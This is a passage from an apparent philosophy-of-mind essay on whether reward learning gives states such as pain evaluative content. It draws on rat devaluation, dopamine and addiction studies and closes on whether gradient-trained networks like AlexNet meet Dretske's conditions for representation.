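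Imagined commands could provide such a measure, because their strength depends on the imagined outcome. However, if their strength reliably matched how much each outcome would benefit the animal, they would carry the same information as evaluations. The dispute would then be about the states' function. Evaluativists would have to show that it includes matching benefit, and imperativists that it is only to produce action.

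Evaluativists also argue that pain gives people a *reason* to act, whereas a bare order may not. Martínez and Barlassina reply that commands motivate directly, while someone who merely represents coffee as good needs a further attitude to be moved to drink it. They add that a command needn't determine what a person intends. A marathon runner in pain may keep running because other motives are stronger. This explains how pain can motivate someone without forcing them, but not why stopping would seem reasonable. A directive theorist could say that the injury provides the reason and the command merely gets the runner to respond to it. Evaluativism still seems to better explain why the runner would find stopping reasonable, though the argument matters less for rats, which may not act for reasons in this sense.

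Evaluativists and imperativists each have an apparent counterexample to the other's view, but neither is decisive. Barlassina describes a patient who looks in the mirror after a botched dental operation and sees that their mouth looks bad, but doesn't find the experience unpleasant because of the anesthetic. An evaluativist could answer that the patient sees the damage and judges it to be bad, without the visual experience itself representing badness. Carruthers points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, though if the unpleasant sight had the content "less of me!", it should make them look away. An imperativist could answer that curiosity is sometimes stronger.

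### States that both describe and direct

A middle position is that valence is a pushmi-pullyu state, which both describes and directs. Carruthers argues that imperativists must accept at least this much, because valence carries information about adaptive value. Barlassina and Hayward already treat an unpleasant pain as a compound of this general kind, in which a representation of a burning disturbance in the hand combines with the command "less of me!".

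But the representation in their compound describes the hand's condition, not how bad that condition is. A state that both describes and directs has evaluative content only if its descriptive part represents something as good or bad. In an actor-critic learner, describing and directing belong to separate states, and only the critic's estimates could plausibly be evaluative. The fact that the actor's preferences are trained is no reason to think that they represent value too.

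## What animal experiments show reward learning puts in place

An animal could learn both a critic's estimates and an actor's preferences, and just watching it press a lever wouldn't show which of them was responsible. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to tell them apart by training animals to work for a food or drink, changing how attractive that food or drink is, and then testing the animals again.

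Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. Training may have left it with only a tendency to press when it sees the lever, or with a stored value for pressing, based on what pressing has brought in the past. Alternatively, the rat may have learned the fact that pressing brings this food, and may combine that fact with a value for the food itself. The food's value could be stored from earlier meals, or the rat's brain could work it out from what the body needs now. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

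| What controls pressing | After the rat comes to find the food disgusting | In a new state of need, before the rat tastes the food in that state |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency to press | No change | No change |
| A stored value for pressing | No change | No change |
| The fact that pressing brings the food, plus a stored value for the food | Pressing falls | No change |
| The same fact, plus a value worked out from present needs | Pressing falls | Pressing changes at once |

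The lever delivers nothing during these tests. If it delivered food, the rat could discover the food's new value by pressing, and its behavior would eventually change regardless of what it had learned before.

### Making a food disgusting

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, they then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also got pellets and injections, but at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing, those with the aversion to the pellets pressed it less than the comparison group.

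A stored value for pressing can't explain the drop in pressing, because every rewarded press had brought a pellet that the rat liked. The rats seem to have remembered which food the lever delivered. That memory is descriptive, and it explains the drop only together with whatever had turned the rats against the pellets. That second factor could be an evaluation ("pellets are bad") or a command ("leave pellets alone").

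Long training can remove this sensitivity. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing for a food they now found disgusting, while rats that had made only 100 did not. Psychologists call such behavior a habit. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite this finding as evidence that a direct link between stimulus and response eventually controls the behavior, though they also note a contrary result by Colwill and Triola.

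Persistent pressing in this test can't show whether a rat's habit is a bare disposition or involves a value, because a rat with a stored value for pressing would keep pressing too. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another explanation, that long training blurs the rat's expectation from "sucrose pellet" to something like "tasty food". Similarly, someone who smells cooking can get hungry without knowing what the food is. A rat with such a vague expectation would still be acting on a fact about what pressing brings, but an aversion to one particular food might not stop it from pressing.

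Dayan and Berridge apply this idea to an experiment by Peter Holland. After long training, a cue for a food that rats had come to dislike still made them work harder at the lever that used to deliver it. But their dislike reduced how often the cue made them put their heads into the food dish.

### Learning what a food is worth

When a food is repeatedly paired with illness, a rat has the chance to taste it again and find it disgusting. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments that tested whether this re-tasting was essential. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received one injection of lithium chloride. Only those that tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson propose that the illness creates a hidden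 link between sugar and sickness. On their account, the rat learns that the drink has become unpleasant only when it drinks some and feels disgust. They call this last step incentive learning.

Changes in hunger have a similar effect. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) report in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* that Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for an unfamiliar food and then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry and tested when full pressed less only if they had already eaten the food while full.

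Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. Their 28 rats tasted a flavored drink either when thirsty or when they had plenty of water, and all learned to press a lever for it when they weren't thirsty. In the test, when the lever delivered no drink, the seven thirsty rats that had tasted the drink while thirsty pressed more than the other three groups of seven. The thirsty rats that had tasted it only when they had plenty of water pressed no more than rats that weren't thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed at similar, high rates, so the drink was about equally rewarding to them.

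These results suggest that the rat stores a value for each food or drink, separately from the information that pressing brings it. This value can be out of date. For example, a hungry rat that has never eaten the food while hungry underrates it. This looks like the kind of error that the accuracy test requires.

The illness experiments suggest that the stored value concerns how pleasant the drink will be rather than how good it is for the rat. Lithium made the rats ill and the sugar water was harmless, so if a rat hasn't yet tasted the drink again, its value for the drink is still about right as an estimate of benefit. When the rat tastes the drink again with disgust, the value becomes a better forecast of pleasure but a worse estimate of benefit. An evaluativist can reply that the learning mechanism evolved because illness after eating is often the food's fault, and that the rat is mistaken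 about benefit, like a person who blames the chicken salad for a virus. Both interpretations fit the behavior.

### A sudden need for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a learned cue could become attractive before an animal had any pleasant experience of what it predicted. When one lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube squirted salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. These outcomes were the same whatever the rats did to the levers. The 12 rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

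After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made them short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. When they later tasted the salt again, they mostly responded with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show for pleasant tastes. The salt lever lost much of its appeal once their sodium levels recovered.

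Value estimates learned only by the temporal difference rule would not have changed so suddenly. Every salt squirt had been disgusting, so the lever's value should have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt with pleasure. A learned tendency to retreat should have persisted too.

A 2009 model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues describes the change by letting the body's state alter the learned value. Leaving out later rewards, the version that Robinson and Berridge use comes to roughly this:

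present motivation = learned value + log κ

The lever's motivational value is its learned value plus log κ, where κ (kappa) represents the effect of the body's present state on the brain's motivational systems. If that state hasn't changed since training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the motivational value equals the learned value. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and the lack of sodium raises log κ to 5, its motivational value becomes +3.

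Dayan and Berridge point out that this describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The brain has to apply the boost to the salt lever alone, so the rat must have learned that this lever predicts *salt*, not just something nasty. But the new value apparently came from the rat's evolved response to a lack of sodium. The mechanism may be fairly simple, since even rats without a neocortex can use what they have learned about salt when they start to need it.

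This is good evidence that an animal's motivation can follow its needs even when its past rewards would lead it to do the opposite. But it doesn't support the view that reward learning creates evaluative content, because the lever's new attraction didn't come from reward. Reward may depend on need, though. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) presents a reinforcement learning model with a drive that measures how far the body is from its normal balance. In such a learner, salt is more rewarding when the body lacks sodium, so the values it learns from reward would correspond more closely to what benefits it.

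### Why tasting matters in some experiments and not in others

Rats had to taste a drink while thirsty before thirst made them work harder for it, yet rats that lacked sodium were drawn to a lever that signaled salt, even though that salt had always disgusted them. One explanation is that different kinds of learning control the two responses. Approaching the salt lever was a Pavlovian response, which a cue triggers whether or not the response achieves anything. Pressing for a drink was an instrumental action, which depends on what the animal has learned about its results. Robinson and Berridge note that, in earlier studies, rats with a new need for salt did not perform the actions that would obtain it until they had tasted salt in that state.

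Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed instead that the brain might work out an outcome's new value immediately but be uncertain about it, so that an established habit keeps control. Tasting the food would then remove the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open, but they report that drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce the motivation that Pavlovian cues produce and leave incentive learning intact, which favors separate mechanisms.

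The division isn't simply between cues and actions, though. Robert Rescorla found that rats performed an action less often after the food it earned had been paired with illness just once, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected this happened because the action in Rescorla's apparatus came immediately before the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to earn sugar water by performing two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received lithium immediately after the sugar session, and the others received it six hours later, too late to create an aversion.

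The next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process influences actions close to the food, while actions further away depend on the value the rat has experienced. The result could also fit Daw's theory if the brain is more certain about an action's outcome when the food is only one step away.

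### What a pulse of dopamine teaches

Researchers can also create a reward signal directly by making dopamine neurons sensitive to light and activating them through an optical fiber. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012) reports that a pulse as brief as a natural response to reward can reinforce an action. If dopamine carries the temporal difference error, a pulse after a cue should also raise the cue's value. The timing of natural dopamine responses supports the theory that dopamine carries this error. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), firing rises when a reward comes early, and when a reward is late, firing drops at the expected time and rises when the reward arrives.

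Melissa Sharpe and colleagues think that dopamine can teach facts as well. Their argument relies on sensory preconditioning, a procedure that *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) explains. An experimenter plays a tone before a light, with no reward, and later pairs the light with food. The rat then expects food when it hears the tone, although food has never followed the tone. To do this, it has to combine the facts it learned in the two stages. In a 2017 experiment, Sharpe and colleagues arranged the first stage so that rats would normally fail to link one cue to the next, because another cue already predicted the second one. A dopamine pulse made the rats learn the link anyway.

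Critics suggested that the pulse had simply made the earlier cue valuable. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe's group measured value separately, for example by testing whether rats would press a lever to produce the cue. The rats learned to link the cues to the events that followed, but there was no evidence that the cues had gained value of their own.

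Two other studies support the value theory. Benjamin Saunders and colleagues (2018) paired a cue with dopamine stimulation and no other reward. When they stimulated the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, rats came to approach the cue and work for it. Stimulating a neighboring region, the substantia nigra, made rats move vigorously when the cue appeared but didn't make the cue attractive. Etienne Maes and colleagues (2020) suppressed the dopamine response to a cue that already predicted food. This prevented rats from learning about a new cue that came before it, as the theory predicts if the response is an error signal that teaches the animal about earlier events.

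These findings conflict only if dopamine plays the same role in learning throughout the brain and in every task, which more recent studies make less likely. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024) reports that the dopamine response to a food cue fell immediately after animals had eaten freely for half an hour, before they could relearn the cue's value. So the response can't depend only on stored values. Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, found that dopamine activity changes when animals acquire an aversion to a taste. However, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* (2022) reports that dopamine followed how long an unpleasant noise lasted, but not how unpleasant it was. Novelty also affects dopamine responses, according to Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and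 colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*.

The most informative recent experiment is in Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*. Mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone on 70 percent of trials and the other on 10 percent, and the two directions occasionally swapped. After the tone, a mouse could lick a dry spout to receive a one-second burst of dopamine stimulation. The mice learned to choose the better direction, but they seemed to be working for the tone rather than the stimulation. When they heard the tone and didn't collect the stimulation, they repeated their choice just as often as when they did collect it. In a version of the task without the tone, other mice did much worse even though they still got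 the stimulation.

This result fits de Font-Reaulx's view that reward signals can shape an estimate of value without being what the estimate is about. If the mice had valued the dopamine signal itself, missing it should have mattered to them. The result also shows that learned value can differ greatly from benefit. Neither the tone nor the stimulation met any need of the mice, so if the value they learned for the tone represents benefit, it was wrong from the start.

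### Neurons that seem to encode value

Recordings from the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, provide more direct evidence of stored values. Animals choose between two actions while the experimenter changes the chances of reward, and the firing rates of some neurons vary with the estimated value of one action. Earlier studies reported that between 12 and 40 percent of neurons did this.

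Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argue that these figures are unreliable. Firing rates and estimated values both drift slowly, and two slowly drifting quantities often appear related by chance. The standard analysis classified 42 percent of simulated neurons with randomly wandering firing rates as value neurons, along with 36 percent of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex in an unrelated experiment. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, in which a neuron's firing must match the estimated values from its own session better than those from other sessions. In one set of real recordings, this test reduced the share classified as value neurons from 32 percent to 3.6 percent.

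Their other criticism bears on the dispute between value and policy. They simulated a policy learner that stored no action values, along with neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing one action. The standard analysis still misclassified 38 percent of these neurons as value neurons. An action's probability rises with its own value and falls with the value of the alternative, but random variation in firing often hides one of these relationships, so the neuron appears to track the value of only one action.

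A better test changes the sum of the two actions' values while keeping the difference between them the same. For example, the chances of reward might be 0.9 and 0.5 in one situation and 0.5 and 0.1 in another. Because the difference is 0.4 in both, a learner might prefer the first action equally strongly each time. A neuron that encodes the first action's value should respond differently in the two situations, but one that encodes only the preference should not.

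In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied with stricter analyses of recordings from 27 rats. Value neurons were still more common than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, even on the test that compares sessions. Depending on the area, between 26 and 63 percent of these neurons also responded to the sum of the values, which a pure preference can't explain. Shin and colleagues found similar results in monkeys whose options varied randomly from trial to trial, so slow drift is unlikely to explain all of the results. But many neurons responded to the difference between the values, and signals for value and preference were mixed.

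Pan-Vazquez and colleagues allowed for slow drift and still found that 20 percent of striatal neurons tracked the values of actions. In the middle part of the striatum, the upper outer zones mainly encoded the difference in value between the two actions, and the lower inner zones mainly encoded how much reward the mouse could expect overall. This somewhat resembles the division between an actor and a critic, though the traditional theory places the critic elsewhere, in the nucleus accumbens. But the experiment can't show that the mice chose by comparing values, because value models and policy models fit their choices about equally well.

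Some neurons may combine evaluating with choosing. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) describes a monkey neuron that fired more the more valuable an object was, but only when the monkey was about to choose it. Such a signal could be a pushmi-pullyu state whose descriptive part concerns value.

### Different contents from the same rewards

The experiments suggest that the same rewards can change several systems at once, whereas Dretske treats recruitment as a single process. A rat that presses for sugar water may learn that pressing brings sugar water, store a value for the drink, become attracted to cues for it and, after long training, form a habit. The first of these states is descriptive, and the habit may be purely directive. The same rewards produced all of these states, but that is no reason to expect them to have the same content.

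The stored value for the drink is the best candidate for learned evaluative content. The experiments also confirm that it does better than Dretske's C on the motivation test, since a new value for the drink changed how much rats pressed the lever without further training in pressing. The effect depends on what the rat has learned about the lever, so the value seems to work as information about the drink rather than as a fixed push toward one movement.

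The accuracy test is harder to apply because most of these experiments change how much an animal likes something without separately changing how good it is for the animal. A more direct experiment would give rats two equally pleasant drinks, only one of which met a bodily need, and delay the benefit so that it couldn't act as an immediate reward. If the rats came to value the drinks differently, it would still be unclear whether they were responding to the benefit itself or to a later reward signal from the body.

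## Whether pain's badness is learned or comes before learning

Most of the animal experiments began with something the animals already liked or disliked. For example, the rats disliked the illness that lithium gave them without being trained to. Pain usually has the same role in learning from punishment. This is awkward for the idea that evaluative content comes from learning within a lifetime, because unpleasant pain is the state that evaluativists most want to explain.

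### The stove and the burn

A child burns a finger on a hot stove and then stays away from it. Some state in the child's brain already indicated the stove before the burn. On Dretske's account, learning recruited that state through the pain, which gave it control over keeping away. The pain itself was not recruited, since the child pulled the finger back the first time without having learned that burns are worth escaping.

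The temporal difference rule leaves the same gap. In the example of the light and the tone, the shock had a value of −1 from the start, and the rule calculated every other value from that number. The theory that learning is a kind of selection doesn't fill the gap either. In Garson's example, an infant learns by trial and error that a piercing cry is more likely to attract its father than a quieter one. The piercing cry may gain a function in this way, but presumably it is selected because the father brings milk or comfort, and the infant didn't have to learn to dislike hunger.

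Lifetime learning may therefore explain why the child dreads the stove without explaining why the burn was bad. Pain can itself become a signal. A runner may learn that a slight twinge in the knee comes before a week of limping, and then find the twinge alarming. But the twinge's new importance comes from the worse pain it predicts.

People can also learn to avoid injury without pain. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, cites evidence that people who can't feel pain learn this almost as well as others do. That is probably too optimistic, since people with this condition often injure themselves badly. A parent's alarm could certainly make a child dread stoves, but it wouldn't explain why the pain of a burn is bad.

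### A newborn's first pain

A nurse pricks a newborn's heel to take blood, and the baby screams and pulls its foot away. Suppose this is the baby's first pain. If a state could represent something as bad only after learning from reward and punishment, this pain would not represent the prick as bad. According to evaluativism, the pain would then not be unpleasant, although pain from the same prick a month later might be.

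Someone could accept that a baby's first pain doesn't represent anything as bad, and say it is only a signal that weakens whatever the baby was doing. The baby's screaming doesn't refute this view, since a reflex could produce it. But if the first few pains can weaken behavior without being unpleasant, it is hard to see how learning would make later pains unpleasant. Imperativists can avoid this problem more easily, because evolution could give a baby a command to protect its heel before the baby has learned anything. Evaluativists can say something similar if they let evolution supply the evaluative content.

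Dretske's later work points in this direction. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he distinguished the content of experiences, which comes from the evolution of the species, from the content of concepts and beliefs, which the individual acquires by learning. In *Experience as Representation*, he argues that experience doesn't depend on concepts. A child who can't count still has a different experience when she sees five fingers than when she sees four, and bees experience movement without a concept of it.

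A thermometer is a rough comparison. Its manufacturer decides which temperature each height of the mercury represents. If a nurse paints a line at 38 degrees, readings above it also mean "call the doctor", but they still represent the same temperatures.

On this division, the baby's experience of the prick gets its content from ancestors in whom such states indicated damage, and concepts such as "needle" and "nurse" come later. This explains how a newborn's pain can have content, but it means that reward learning isn't the source of whatever evaluative content the experience has. It also doesn't show that the inherited content is evaluative, since the same history would fit a non-evaluative content such as "damage in the heel". Dretske holds that the qualities we experience are objective physical properties, so badness would have to be one too. Cutter and Tye's proposal that badness is aptness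 to harm would meet this condition.

Dretske acknowledges that if experience depends on history, two biologically identical organisms with different histories could have different experiences. Suppose a baby came together by accident and matched the newborn molecule for molecule. It would scream at the prick, but because it had no ancestors, its state would represent nothing as bad, and an evaluativist would have to conclude that it wasn't suffering. Dretske thinks that a better understanding of experience may make such results tolerable, but they seem harder to tolerate for pain than for color. An account based on lifetime learning has the same problem, because the accidental baby hasn't learned anything yet.

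### Where learned value comes from

These cases suggest a regress argument. Each learned value, such as the value the lamp has for the rat, derives from another value. If all values were learned, there would be no original value from which the others could derive.

Under the temporal difference rule, if every value starts at 0 and no reward or punishment ever arrives, every error is 0 and the values don't change. Values that start above or below 0 move toward 0, as the tone's value began to do after the experimenter disconnected the shock generator.

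Chains of learned value in real animals are short. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes an experiment that began with a shock to a dog's front paw. The dog learned that a touch on its hind paw signaled the shock, then that the sound of bubbling water signaled the touch, and finally that a tone signaled the bubbling. At each step the dog's defensive reaction started later and was weaker, and many attempts to add a fourth signal failed. Chains that started from food ended after two signals.

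To stop the causal regress, the brain only has to treat some signal as a punishment without having learned to. But that doesn't explain why the signal should be a standard of good and bad. An engineer could build a learner for which hearing the word "Tuesday" counts as −1. It would learn to avoid people who were about to say the word, even though nothing about Tuesdays would be bad for it.

One answer is that evolution supplies the standard. Injury works as punishment for animals because ancestors that learned from their injuries left more offspring, whereas the engineer's learner has no such history. This is probably the evaluativist's best answer, but it is an open question whether selection gives a state the function of tracking an animal's welfare or only its reproductive success. The evaluativist must also show that the signal's function is to track harm and not just to produce avoidance.

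Another answer is that reward needs no further standard. On this view, asking whether punishment is really bad for a creature is like asking whether the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram really weighed a kilogram. The problem is that a basic pain could then never misrepresent badness. Melzack describes an experiment in which dentists filled cavities on both sides of patients' mouths, working painlessly on one side and roughly, with no anesthetic, on the other. More than thirty patients developed severe pain that lasted for months in the roughly treated tooth, and a single injection of the anesthetic procaine ended it permanently.

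An evaluativist would naturally say that such a pain represents something as badly wrong with the tooth when nothing is. But if punishment sets the standard of accuracy, the pain is accurate. A defender of that standard can reply that months of toothache are bad for the patient whatever the state of the tooth. That is true, but it shows only that the pain itself is bad, whereas evaluativists say that the pain represents a condition of the tooth as bad.

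A third possibility is that learning changes the basic punishments too. Melzack notes that some patients who had a lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the front of the brain, said they still had their pain but it no longer bothered them. He suggests that the operation stopped childhood emotional learning from influencing the pain. If so, part of what makes an adult's pain unpleasant is learned. But the operation could equally have interrupted a response present from birth, so we need evidence from animals with different upbringings.

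### Dogs that returned to a flame

In 1957 Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott published an experiment on Scottish terriers that had grown up in isolation. Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues report in *Cutaneous Sensory Mechanisms* that when an experimenter touched the noses of ten of these dogs with flaming matches, seven made no attempt to escape apart from reflex movements. Three of those seven repeatedly poked their noses into the flame and sniffed at it. Only three of the ten squealed. The dogs responded to needle jabs in almost the same way.

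Melzack's 1954 thesis describes two earlier dogs, Sandy and Clipper, in more detail. From the age of four weeks to eight months, they lived in cages with sponge rubber along the inside edges. Melzack then put them in an enclosure where one side of the floor gave shocks. Four normally raised dogs learned to avoid that side after an average of 4.3 shocks, but neither Sandy nor Clipper had learned to after 50. They also walked into lighted matches five or six times a day for five days. Melzack concluded that such dogs seemed not to perceive pain as pain until they had spent considerable time in a normal environment.

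If so, the badness of a burn may depend on what an animal has lived through. However, another of Melzack's tests is evidence against this. He chased the dogs with a toy car that shocked them on contact. Normal dogs learned to avoid it after an average of two shocks. For the first 12 shocks, Clipper squealed but stayed where he was. He spent the next 18 trials dashing about wildly, often back into the car. From the 31st trial on, he avoided it as precisely as a normal dog. Sandy ended up sitting tensely in a corner with his back to the car.

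Clipper's only apparent reason to avoid the car was that it shocked him. If the shocks hadn't already been bad for him in some way, it is unclear what could have taught him to keep away. He may have been able to find pain unpleasant without understanding what was hurting him or how to escape it. Clipper is only one dog, but strong shocks also greatly disturbed all ten terriers in the later experiment.

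Melzack offers two explanations that don't require pain's badness to be learned. One is that the unfamiliar world outside the cage excited the cage-raised dogs so much that only a very strong stimulus could stand out. The other is that the difference came from the normally raised dogs, which had learned to fear pain and so reacted to weaker stimuli. *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog* (Fox and Stelzner, 1966) includes a third explanation, which concerns other dogs raised in partial isolation. Researchers thought these dogs reacted oddly to possible dangers because their fear reactions had developed abnormally.

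Melzack and colleagues later studied isolated beagles to test the idea that overexcitement kept the dogs from attending to pain. Two of them had learned to find food behind a white card and not a black one. When the experimenters swapped the cards, these two kept making errors for much longer than three normal littermates did. Because the task involved no pain, their errors suggest a general problem with attention.

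But excitement at new surroundings can't explain everything the researchers saw. Some of the beagles caught their hind paws in the wire floors of their own cages. They ate little or nothing for up to five days but otherwise seemed alert, and they struggled violently only when someone opened the cage door. Their loss of appetite suggests the injury did affect them, even though they didn't react as a normal dog would. The experiments give good evidence that a dog's upbringing affects how it responds to injury, but much weaker evidence that a dog has to learn to find a burn unpleasant.

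### Shocks that signal food, and the taste for chili

Learning might also remove the badness of a pain that an animal already finds unpleasant. Pavlov reports experiments by Eroféeva in which a strong electric current regularly came before food. The dogs stopped defending themselves against the current and instead turned toward the place where food usually appeared, smacked their lips and salivated. The same thing happened when a burn, or a prick deep enough to draw blood, replaced the current.

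Value learning can explain part of this even if the shock itself remains just as bad. If the food is valuable enough, it outweighs the shock, as it did for the starving rat at the electrified floor. The dog should then welcome the shock, as someone might welcome a painful injection that cures a disease.

However, someone who welcomes an injection usually still winces, whereas Eroféeva's dogs showed no appreciable change in pulse or breathing, which normally change a great deal when a dog is hurt. Either learning had made the shock less unpleasant, or the expectation of food had suppressed the pain itself. In the first case, learning would have produced an evaluative error, because a burn damages the skin whether or not food follows.

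Pavlov's own explanation is that the nervous impulse switched from the defensive reaction to the feeding reaction, and that this can happen only when the feeding reaction is stronger. As evidence, he points out that the training failed when the current passed through skin directly over bone, where an injury is more dangerous. This limit suggests that learning can adjust the badness of some injuries, but only within a ranking the dog already has.

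People seem to come to like the burn of chili itself. Improbable Research (2010) quotes the psychologist Paul Rozin's observation that nearly everyone over five or six in a Mexican village liked the burn. The village's animals ate chili daily in leftovers without coming to prefer it. Rozin told KVNF (2015) that he had offered some of the pigs and dogs a choice between a plain cheese cracker and one with chili sauce, and none had preferred the chili. He regards turning an inborn aversion into a pleasure as a special human characteristic, though he and a colleague later wrote a paper on acquired preferences for spicy food in chimpanzees.

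According to Rozin, the signal that reaches the brain doesn't change, so the difference must be in what the brain does with it. The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* mentions a simpler possibility, that people who often eat chili become less sensitive to it. This could explain why they stop minding the burn, but not why they seek it out. In 1980, Rozin and Deborah Schiller tested people with increasingly spicy doses and connected the liking for chili with thrill-seeking, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Some Humans Love Chili Peppers?* If that explanation is right, the burn might remain somewhat unpleasant, as fear does on a roller coaster, while people enjoy the experience as a whole.

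Other explanations of why people come to like chili appeal to its benefits. Chili has antimicrobial properties, and Rozin's *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions* lists vitamins A and C and cooling through sweat among the possible advantages of eating it. If people came to like chili because it did them good, the new liking might represent it as good. But repeated exposure at family meals would probably produce the same liking in someone who got no benefit.

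A mouthful of chili feels like a burn but normally does no such damage. If the original aversion represents injury as bad, it is therefore inaccurate, and learning not to mind the burn removes an error. In Eroféeva's dogs, the same kind of learning may have removed an accurate evaluation. In both cases, accuracy depends on whether the body is being harmed, and learning didn't set that standard.

### Drug-seeking as a rogue process

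Addictive drugs make it especially important to know where the standard comes from. Garson and Papineau point out that cocaine, nicotine, alcohol and several other drugs directly cause a large release of dopamine, whether or not anything good has happened. The brain then keeps the connections that led to the drug, as it normally keeps those that led to food.

Garson and Papineau call this a rogue selection process because it is a by-product of the normal learning system. That system evolved to select behavior that brings biologically rewarding outcomes, using dopamine only as a means, whereas the rogue process selects for dopamine release itself. But the rogue process still keeps some connections and not others because of their effects, so on Garson and Papineau's generalized theory of function, those connections acquire the function of leading the user to the drug.

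Suppose the sight of a cigarette pack produces a state, D, in a smoker's brain, and D makes him reach for the pack. If D's function comes from the rogue process, reaching succeeds when it brings nicotine, so by Papineau's recipe D means something like "nicotine here". D is false if the pack is empty and true if it is full. Nicotine isn't good for the smoker, but D doesn't represent it *as* good, so D can't be wrong about whether it is.

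If D instead derives its function from the evolved learning system, it might mean "something beneficial here", which is false even when the pack is full. Garson and Papineau reject this derivation because the drug bypasses what the system evolved to do. But such a bypass doesn't always remove the error. If a duckling's imprinting mechanism fixes on a boot, we naturally say the duckling mistakes the boot for its mother. A smoker's brain might similarly misrepresent nicotine as beneficial.

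The smoker may also have a value estimate for cigarettes, separate from D. Suppose the drug's dopamine acts as a prediction error of +1 that expectation never cancels, as some computational models of addiction roughly assume. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.5 with each cigarette and reaches 10 after twenty. With an ordinary reward of 1, it would level off at 1. The smoker's estimate would therefore be far too high as a forecast of reward, but it would represent the cigarette as better than it is only if such estimates represent benefit.

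Even then, the estimate may not be what makes the smoker smoke. The hospitalized heroin users worked hard for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless. Their learned state could have been a strong urge with only directive content. Obeying such an urge could be disastrous even if the urge misrepresents nothing.

Garson and Papineau add that the rogue process also operates in ordinary learning, where it usually selects the same behavior as the evolved system. A rat's connection for eating red food would then have been selected both for bringing food and for causing dopamine release. Its activity could mean "edible" or "dopamine release coming", and in the rat's normal life both are true at the same time. Drugs can cause dopamine release without any such benefit, but the generalized theory counts both selection processes as real sources of function, so it gives no reason to prefer either content.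 To say that a smoker's brain is mistaken about what is good for him, we have to give priority to the evolved system.

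## Whether gradient-based training counts as recruitment by reward

An artificial neural network has no evolved learning system that sets a standard of good and bad for it. If its inner states have functions, those functions must come from its training, its designers or its users. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Engineers usually train it by gradient descent, which changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the network's error or raises its reward. This gives the network new abilities, but it may not be the kind of process that led the bird's inner state to represent red pellets.

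### An image classifier that meets Dretske's conditions

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and gradient descent then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this training was enough to meet Dretske's conditions for action. After some training, a pattern of activity in AlexNet occurs when the picture shows a panda. Training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because the pattern occurred with pandas, and would have connected it to "teapot" if it had occurred with teapots.

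Dretske's theory therefore seems to imply that the pattern represents pandas and that labeling the picture is an action. Butlin accepts that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but doesn't think it acts. Something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

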